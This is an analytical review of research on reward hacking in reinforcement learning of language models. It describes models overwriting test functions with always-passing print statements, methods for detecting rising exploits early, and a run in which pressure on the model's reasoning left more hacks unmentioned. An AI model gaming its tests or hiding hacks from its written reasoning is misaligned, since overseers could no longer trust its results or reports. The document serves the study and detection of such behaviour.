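In *From Rebound to Remedy*, the hacking rate fell and then rose again during training, so the log-odds of hacking do not always rise throughout training. Two language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters were trained on medium and hard programming problems and were allowed to overwrite the test function. From the first step, a large share of outputs contained attempts to do this. Most attempts failed because the rewritten tests contained checks that the model's own solution could not pass. Between about steps 10 and 25, the models mostly attempted honest solutions. After that, they went back to rewriting the tests, now using print statements that always passed. The same three phases appeared in five runs with different random seeds for each model.

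Three behaviors with steadily changing odds can produce this pattern. Suppose 70% of outputs start as failed rewrites, 30% as honest attempts and 0.01% as working rewrites. Each step adds 0.2 to the log-odds of an honest attempt relative to a failed rewrite, and 0.5 to the log-odds of a working rewrite relative to a failed one.

| Step | Failed rewrites | Honest attempts | Working rewrites | All rewrites |
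|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 30% | 0.01% | 70% |
| 10 | 24% | 76% | 0.5% | 24% |
| 15 | 10% | 87% | 3% | 13% |
| 20 | 4% | 85% | 11% | 15% |
| 25 | 1% | 62% | 37% | 38% |
| 30 | 0.2% | 27% | 73% | 73% |
| 40 | 0% | 2% | 98% | 98% |

The total share of rewrites falls until around step 15 and then climbs steeply, although no behavior's rate of gain ever changes. This happens because "hacking" here covers two behaviors, a poorly rewarded one that dies out and a well-rewarded one that starts out rare.

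The same arithmetic explains why hacking takes over sooner when honest attempts earn little reward. Working rewrites overtake honest attempts at step 27 in this example. If honest attempts gained 0.4 per step instead of 0.2, this would happen at step 80, and if they gained 0.5, it would never happen. The experiments showed the same pattern. On easier problems, one of the two models kept solving honestly and never returned to hacking, while the other, which solved fewer problems, still did. The tighter the limit on how many correct solutions could contribute to an update, the sooner hacking returned.

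The team suggests that the strategy may also have changed because the models learned during the honest phase what kind of output passes, which made their later hacks more effective. In that case the models gained a new skill during the run, and a constant rise in log-odds would not describe how the working rewrite got started. Measuring the probability of print-based rewrites from the first step would help decide between these explanations. A steady rise from a tiny starting value would favor simple competition, and a flat line followed by a sudden rise would favor a new skill.

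### Whether anything moves before the cliff

The log-odds explanation implies that an exploit should become more likely long before anyone sees it. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried to detect this early increase with importance sampling, which estimates the probability of a rare event by making it happen more often and then correcting for that.

Suppose a model begins its reasoning with a certain phrase once in 10,000 outputs, and an exploit follows half of the time. A second model begins with that phrase once in 10 outputs. Researchers can have the first model continue the second model's openings and count each resulting exploit as 0.0001/0.1, or one thousandth, of an exploit, because the second model writes the phrase 1,000 times as often. The estimated exploit rate is then 0.1 · 0.5 · 0.001, or 1 in 20,000. This matches the first model's true rate and takes a few dozen samples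 instead of many thousands.

To get suitable phrases, EleutherAI trained a copy of the model on exploits without any reasoning, then let the copy write out its reasoning. It used the start of that reasoning to prompt the original model at different points in its training. EleutherAI trained the original model to imitate exploits rather than using reinforcement learning, because imitation was cheaper and more predictable. The table gives the results, with the log-odds of the measured rate added.

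| Checkpoint | Measured exploit rate | Log-odds | Importance-sampling estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029% | −8.1 | 0.0000003% |
| 6 | 0.30% | −5.8 | 0.005% |
| 15 | 0.45% | −5.4 | 0.000005% |
| 25 | 1.1% | −4.5 | 0.031% |
| 44 | 6.6% | −2.6 | 1.2% |
| 76 | 35% | −0.6 | 140% |
| 100 | 44% | −0.2 | 110% |
| 228 | 61% | 0.4 | 110% |

The method failed to measure rare exploits accurately. Its early estimates were too low by a factor of several hundred to 100,000, and its later ones exceeded 100%, which is impossible for a probability. The researchers traced the early error to the reasoning that preceded real exploits. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of exploits followed reasoning that contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass". These exploits looked accidental, and prompts that began with deliberate cheating missed them. By checkpoint 44, only 16.7% of exploits followed reasoning without such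 words.

The trend in the estimates was more useful. The researchers used the first few checkpoints to predict which types of exploit would later exceed a rate of 10%. By the second cutoff, around checkpoint 14, the slope of the estimates was higher for all six types that later exceeded 10% than for any of the ten cases that did not. However, eight of those ten cases came from models that had never trained on exploits, so the method mostly had to distinguish between kinds of training. EleutherAI acknowledges that this is much easier than predicting the outcome of a single reinforcement learning run.

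If the checkpoint numbers count training steps, the log-odds of the exploit rose by about 0.08 per step between checkpoints 15 and 76, as the exploit rate went from under 1% to 35%. After that they rose much more slowly. Imitation should slow down in this way, because in the simple two-action case the gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the exploit. This factor is nearly constant while the exploit is rare and shrinks as it becomes common. The slowdown was greater than this formula predicts, perhaps because the figures combine exploits that started to rise at different times.

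#### Precursors in the model's own assessments

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* looks for warning signs in a model's assessments of solutions. The team trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against an incomplete set of tests with three known exploits. At regular intervals during training, they showed the model the same solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether a limited test would accept it, and how to pass the test without solving the task. Two other AI models graded the answers.

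The grades for the model's assessments of correctness passed 0.25 at about step 27, those for its predictions about the test at step 47, and those for its explanations of the exploit at step 103. Sustained hacking, defined as a rate of at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations, began at about step 164. The share of solutions that passed the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and later fell to 12%.

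These dates depend on where the team put the cut-offs. If the log-odds of hacking rose by 0.1 per step, the hacking rate would pass 0.1% about 58 steps before it passed 25%, and 1% about 35 steps before. A lead of a few dozen steps therefore does not prove that a separate capability came first, because researchers who read enough outputs would see a similar gap between low and high hacking rates.

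The team partly dealt with this by comparing checkpoints with similar current hacking rates. Among checkpoints that hacked in less than 5% of outputs, those with the lowest combined grades hacked in 5% of outputs twenty steps later, while those with the highest grades hacked in 37%. But the group below 5% puts a checkpoint at 0.1% together with one at 4%. If the log-odds of hacking rose by 0.1 per step, the first would reach 0.7% after twenty steps and the second 23%, so the grades might only show which checkpoints were closer to 5%. It is harder to explain this way why checkpoints that already hacked in 15% to 30% of outputs but had low grades reached only 25%, less than the high-grade checkpoints that started below 5%. The grades apparently carry some information about how fast hacking will grow, as well as how common it is.

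An experiment that changed the reward gives similar evidence. At step 180, when the model hacked in 40% of outputs, the team switched to the complete tests. Hacking fell to 6% in 20 steps and then to 3%, but the model's grades stayed almost the same. After 80 steps the team restored the flawed tests, and hacking returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. The higher starting point explains much of the difference. Between steps 164 and 180 of the original run, the log-odds of hacking rose by about 0.043 per step, and at that rate the climb from 3% to 25% would take 55 steps. The model took only 22, which suggests that it had kept something that made relearning faster.

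The grades did not always match behavior. An instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters had the highest grades in a comparison of model families and training types, at 0.82, but it hacked in only 48% of outputs. The team also calls the effect of model size "threshold-like", because models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters ended with hacking rates of 8%, 48% and 65%. These rates were measured after a fixed amount of training, and in log-odds they are −2.4, −0.1 and 0.6. Three points are not enough to tell whether there is a size threshold or smaller models learn the exploit more slowly.

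#### Hacking hidden in averages

Hacking might also begin on a few prompts before it shows up in the average. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) compared 1,920 pairs of answers, each to the same prompt at two neighboring checkpoints, from small models about the size of GPT-2. It counted a pair as reward hacking if the proxy reward rose and an AI judge's score fell. In 3 of 12 settings, individual prompts showed this pattern but the checkpoint averages did not.

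Pairs in which the proxy score rises and the judge's score falls are weak evidence of reward hacking, because chance alone produces many of them. In the most aggressively optimized setting, both scores changed in 120 pairs. The proxy rose and the judge's score fell in 37 of them, both rose in 26, both fell in 27, and the proxy fell while the judge's score rose in 30. If the two scores moved independently, each outcome would occur about 30 times on average. A standard test of association gives a p-value of about 0.2, so these counts do not show that higher proxy reward went with lower judged quality.

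Abahana also trained a simple statistical model to predict which prompts would show hacking at the next checkpoint. Given one prompt that did and one that did not, the model ranked the first as more likely 82% of the time. It flagged 79% of the prompts that showed hacking, but only one in six of its flags was correct. Some test prompts also appeared in the training data, so the model may do worse on new prompts.

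### The detector is part of the metric

A hacking rate depends on what counts as a hack. The three-phase study would have shown hacking from the first step if it counted every attempt to rewrite the tests, but a sudden jump at about step 25 if it counted only successful attempts. Deng and colleagues count failed attempts as hacks. They also count correct solutions that come with a rigged test function, so a policy can cross their 50% mark while it still solves many problems. For their second loophole, which rewards programs that pass only the visible examples, they count a program as a hack only if it fails every hidden test, so they would not count one that memorizes the examples but happens to pass a hidden test. These differences make it hard to compare onsets across studies.

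Reward pressure on a model's written reasoning can also make that reasoning a less reliable measure of hacking. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run, separate from any production model, in which the reward put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Over the run, hacking-related words in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model wrote about hacking roughly as often at the end as at the start.

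To see how far the measures can diverge, suppose the run starts with 100 hacks per batch and hacks increase by the same 26% as the suspicious features.

| What a researcher counts | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks found from the solutions | 100 | 126 | up 26% |
| Hacks that the reasoning mentions | 89 | 80 | down 10% |
| Hacks that the reasoning does not mention | 11 | 46 | four times as many |

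A researcher who relied on the model's reasoning would report a slight improvement, and one who counted hacking-related words would report a large one. If the pressure later stopped and the model began to mention its hacks again, both would see an apparent sudden increase in hacking, even though the model had been hacking all along.

Detectors that look for known exploits have a similar weakness. In the experiments with three exploits, the team at one point fixed two and left the third open. Within 60 steps, the remaining exploit appeared in 49% to 61% of outputs, depending on which one it was, and accounted for 85% to 91% of all hacks. A detector built for only the two fixed exploits would have missed most of the hacking.

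### Which cliffs the log-odds explanation covers

The gradual-growth explanation works best when the policy can already produce the exploit, the grading rewards it throughout, and the hacking rate passes through intermediate values as it rises. *SimHack* covers such cases, and its predictions are the strongest evidence that many sudden jumps in training plots are gradual growth from a tiny start. *From Rebound to Remedy* also fits, provided that researchers track each exploit separately.

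The explanation also limits how far the hacking rate can move between two checkpoints. If the log-odds have been rising by 0.1 per step, ten steps can take the rate from 10% to about 23%. Reaching 90% would require the log-odds to rise by 4.4 instead of 1. Plain policy gradient allows faster changes around a 50% rate, but the log-odds should still change at a speed proportional to p(1−p). A jump that fits neither pattern needs another cause, such as a change in the reward or in the order of the training problems, or an exploit that has just started to increase reward because the model has become more skilled, as in the two-behavior model described earlier.

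Growth from a small probability also cannot explain the sudden rise of an exploit that the policy almost never produces at first. At a chance of 1 in a billion and 256 outputs per step, the policy would produce the exploit about once in 4 million steps. If hacking takes over within a few hundred steps, something else must have made the exploit more likely first. It may have spread from a similar exploit on other problems, as *SimHack* allows, or the model may have learned skills from honest work that made the exploit easier to find. A plot of the hacking rate shows the takeover but not whether that earlier change was sudden.
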